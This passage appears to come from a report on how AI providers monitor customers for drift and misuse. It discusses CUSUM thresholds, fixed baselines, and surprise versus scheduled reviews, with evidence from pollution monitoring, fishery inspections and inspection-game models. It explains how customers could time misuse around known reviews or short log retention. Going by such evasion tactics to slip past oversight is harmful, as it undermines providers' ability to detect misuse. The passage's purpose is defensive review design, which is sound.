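A CUSUM test designed for a rise to 2 per cent can miss a smaller one. At a flagged share of about 1.44 per cent, the additions to the running total and the subtractions from it cancel out, and below that the total tends to fall back to zero. A customer whose share settles at 1.2 per cent could go unnoticed for years. The provider could design a test for a rise to 1.2 per cent, but with the same threshold it would need about 61,000 requests to detect the rise, or 20 months for this customer. Yearly reviews that each miss half of all drift would detect it slightly sooner on average.

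Providers can make slow change harder to see by updating what they consider normal. If software recalculates the customer's usual share from last month's traffic, the share can double over a year without standing out in any single month. Keeping the baseline from the date of approval prevents this, but a customer whose business has changed for good reasons will keep triggering alarms. A reviewer who accepts such a change should set a new baseline and record why.

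Small patches can add up unnoticed in R-BED too. Srivastava recommends a limit on accumulated change, which could be as simple as treating every tenth patch as a major change.

### Customers who know the schedule

The review formula assumes that drift starts at a random time, but a customer who intends to misuse a model can stop just before the annual review and start again the day after.

Air pollution monitoring shows that people respond to a known schedule. Many US monitoring sites measure particles in the air only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates in advance. Using 13 years of satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and there was no gap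 around sites that measured every day. Local governments were also 10 per cent more likely to issue air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some helped to coordinate the reductions.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) found a larger difference at sites that measure every third day, where fine-particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher when the monitors were off. Pollution was also about 4 per cent higher when daily sites were offline. Daily sites have no published days off, so something other than the schedule probably explains part of the 9 per cent. The inspectors found no evidence of deliberate wrongdoing at any particular site.

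*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports a randomised trial of inspection schedules in Chile, run with the national fisheries agency during a September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Inspectors visited some markets at predictable times, such as every Tuesday at 10 a.m., and others at unpredictable times. The researchers then sent people posing as shoppers to check whether they could still buy the fish.

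Unpredictable visits reduced the availability of illegal hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no intervention. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, too small a drop to distinguish from no effect. Sellers had learned to hide the fish, or to put it on ice and say they had bought it before the ban.

Inspecting twice a week reduced availability by 7 points, while inspecting weekly reduced it by 16, perhaps because sellers who saw the inspectors more often learned their habits sooner. These estimates are very uncertain, so the trial is better evidence for making visits unpredictable than for making them less frequent. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) reached the same conclusions on both points in *Slippery Fish*, a later version of the study.

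Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the classic version, in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover and the other side can count the visits. Both sides do best by choosing at random when to act. If the inspector can commit to the right probabilities in advance, the other side obeys the law for as long as any visits remain. A provider that promises "one surprise review a year" therefore makes a mistake, because after the review each customer knows it won't be reviewed again that year.

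Surprise reviews need to be frequent enough that a customer can expect to lose more from misuse than it gains. Suppose a month of misuse is worth *G* to a customer, and a customer who gets caught loses that gain and also an account worth *L*. Misuse stops paying when the monthly chance of getting caught exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). With illustrative values of $10,000 for *G* and $90,000 for *L*, that is 10 per cent. If a review catches half of all misuse, the provider needs a 20 per cent chance of reviewing the customer each month, which means one review every five months on average. If the customer can easily switch to another provider and would lose only $10,000, the required chance of getting caught rises to 50 per cent, and the provider would have to review the customer every month. Even frequent reviews may not deter a customer planning a single large attack, because it may not care about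 losing the account.

However, a provider that switches entirely to surprise reviews will be slower to find customers who drifted unintentionally. If reviews happen at completely random times with an average gap of *T*, the average wait for the next one is *T*, compared with *T*/2 on a fixed schedule, and drift goes unnoticed for *T*/*q* on average. With *T* = 1 year and *q* = 0.5, that is 2 years instead of 1.5.

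*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. Regular reviews are best when the inspector mainly wants information, and random ones when it mainly wants to keep people honest. For an AI provider, this suggests regular reviews to find honest drift and surprise reviews to discourage misuse. When both goals matter, the best policy in the model leaves recently inspected firms alone for a fixed time. The inspector then inspects some of them and moves the rest into a group that it inspects at random. Srivastava similarly reserves part of the monitoring budget for random audits, which also cover low-risk systems.

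Predictable reviews can make sense even when customers may break the rules. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an inspector who wants people to report their own violations, and finds that the best policy is to inspect at regular intervals and suspend inspections while a reported violation lasts. AI providers depend heavily on customers to report new owners, tools and uses, so they have a reason to treat a customer who reports a change promptly better than one who waits for the provider to discover it.

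How often reviews happen matters less if each one covers the whole period since the last. A customer who behaves well for a week before the annual review gains little if the reviewer also looks at a random sample of requests from the other 51 weeks. This requires keeping a year of logs, or at least a sample of them. If the logs go back only 30 days, the customer needs to behave well for only one month a year.
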